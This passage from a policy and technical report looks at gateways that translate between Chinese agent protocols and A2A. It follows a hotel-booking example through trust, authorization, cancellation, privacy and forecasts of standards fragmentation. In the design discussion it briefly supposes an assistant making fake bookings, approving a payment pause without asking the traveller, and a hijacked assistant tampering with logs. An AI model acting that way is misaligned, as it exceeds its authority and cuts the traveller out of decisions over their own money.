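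The hotel's software does not recognise the issuer of the Chinese certificate. The gateway therefore checks the certificate itself and logs in to the hotel with its own credentials, so the hotel learns only which gateway it is dealing with. If the assistant starts making fake bookings, the hotel may have to either tolerate them or block all of the gateway's customers. In the other direction, the signature on the hotel agent's A2A card covers the card's exact contents, so translating the card invalidates the signature. The gateway can sign the translated card, but then the assistant has to trust the gateway. The gateway could also attach the original card for any assistant able to check it.

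The €800 limit is easy to lose because no standard field carries it. The gateway can drop the limit, enforce it or refuse the job, and only enforcing it gives the traveller what they asked for. The gateway also can't just copy the assistant's permissions. As Justin Richer told the IETF session, rights often expand within a limited scope when work crosses a boundary. For example, the hotel agent has to change the hotel's reservation system, which the traveller cannot do. If the gateway instead holds one broad permission for all its customers, a mistake could put a stranger's room on this traveller's bill.

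The hotel agent pauses before charging the card and marks its task as waiting for authorization. Li and colleagues leave human involvement to the application, so the Chinese side may have no message that means "a person must decide". A carelessly built gateway could pass on the pause as an ordinary question, which the assistant might answer without asking the traveller. Even if the traveller approves a refundable room at €780, the hotel receives only a "yes" from the gateway, with no record of the terms the traveller saw. The traveller's phone could sign the price, dates and cancellation terms. That signature would be good evidence in a dispute, provided the gateway forwarded the signed text unchanged and the hotel's software could read it.

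Stopping the booking is even harder. In the draft by Li and colleagues, an agent ends a session by sending a termination message, and both sides then reject any further messages about that session, whereas A2A's cancel command applies to a task. If the gateway closes the session without sending the cancel command, the hotel agent continues the booking and charges the €780. The assistant might then reject the message reporting the charge because the session is closed. A well-designed gateway would send the cancel command, wait for the task's final status and tell the traveller before closing the session.

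A translating gateway handles data on who the traveller is, where they will stay and what they pay. It also holds the only list that matches session numbers in China with task numbers in Spain. Without the list, a missing booking would be hard to trace across the border, but if the gateway keeps it, a government with power over the gateway's operator can demand it. A company with offices in both countries could face demands from both governments. Nicholas Jones suggested at the IETF session that agents could pass trust in a request across a boundary without necessarily passing on the requester's identity. The hotel would then know that it will be paid and could learn the guest's name at check-in.

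Li and colleagues avoid some of this exposure. Their gateways apply security policy and help agents find each other, then let the agents exchange data directly. But the gateways can't translate data that doesn't pass through them, so this works only if both agents already share a protocol. Their example for mobile networks is less private, because equipment in the operator's core network must analyse what the user wants before agents start work, and interception laws already apply to many such networks.

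### The case for inspecting traffic at the gateway

A gateway can also add protection that one side lacks. It could hold every payment until the traveller confirms it, whatever the hotel's protocol requires, and compare the final price with the approved one. Like the banks' monitoring devices, it could keep a log that a hijacked assistant could not alter. If a hotel agent proved fraudulent, one gateway could cut it off for thousands of travellers. No agent protocol now guarantees any of these protections, so a good gateway might leave a traveller safer than a direct connection would.

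This argument is strongest when the traveller, or a company acting for its staff, chooses the gateway and can stop using it. It is much weaker when the law requires everyone to use one of a few approved gateways, because the operator has little reason to protect users from itself or from the state. Concentrating users on a few gateways also makes a breach worse, as in the Athens and Salt Typhoon cases. A gateway would hold payments and travel plans as well as messages.

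Some of the risk depends on the gateway's design. A gateway can check an approval that the traveller has signed without being able to forge one, and it can forward an encrypted passport number that only the hotel can read. It still needs access to the price to enforce a limit. Inspecting more data allows the gateway to protect more, but also means it can reveal more.

### How far to trust the forecasts

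SESEC's forecast of compulsory codes has the firmest basis, because Chinese officials have announced the plan. Its forecast that China will take its protocols abroad is based on China's past behaviour. Chinese companies' current use of MCP and A2A is evidence against separate blocs, though a new law or export control could change the companies' plans quickly.

The warnings about fragmentation rest mainly on analogy, and the closest analogies suggest the opposite. TD-SCDMA, China's 3G standard, was expensive, and China returned to common standards within one generation. The restrictions on Huawei disrupted committees for three years but did not split 5G. However, neither case involved a compulsory register, so they provide little evidence about whether national identity rules would fade in the same way.

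Most forecasters also have interests of their own. The American and transatlantic institutes argue for more government action on standards, and Nagino advises companies on economic security. Chinese officials want a larger role in writing the rules, and the IETF proponents wanted a working group. These interests help explain why so many describe fragmentation as a serious danger that their own plan would prevent, though their forecasts could still be right.

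A common core with national rules for identity and logging seems more likely than the other two futures combined. This outcome fits what Chinese companies are deploying and what their government plans to require. Several events could overturn that judgement.

| Event | When to look | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| China drafts its compulsory identity-code standard | By the end of 2027, though China has set no date | A common core if it accepts foreign identifiers; a move towards blocs if foreign agents need Chinese ones; one common set if the codes stay voluntary |
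| The IETF's DAWN group finishes its discovery protocol | December 2027, the target in its draft charter | A common core or common set if both Chinese and American products adopt it |
| The ITU holds its next standardisation assembly | 2028 | An effort to spread the Chinese design if China proposes its agent protocols there |
| US rules force Huawei or Alibaba out of the AAIF | Any time | Separate blocs, especially if Chinese companies then stop following new versions of MCP |

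Researchers could also collect better data before then by repeating Zhou and colleagues' survey of public MCP servers every six months in China. A steady count of servers after the codes became compulsory would be evidence of a common core, while a sharp fall would be an early sign of separate blocs.
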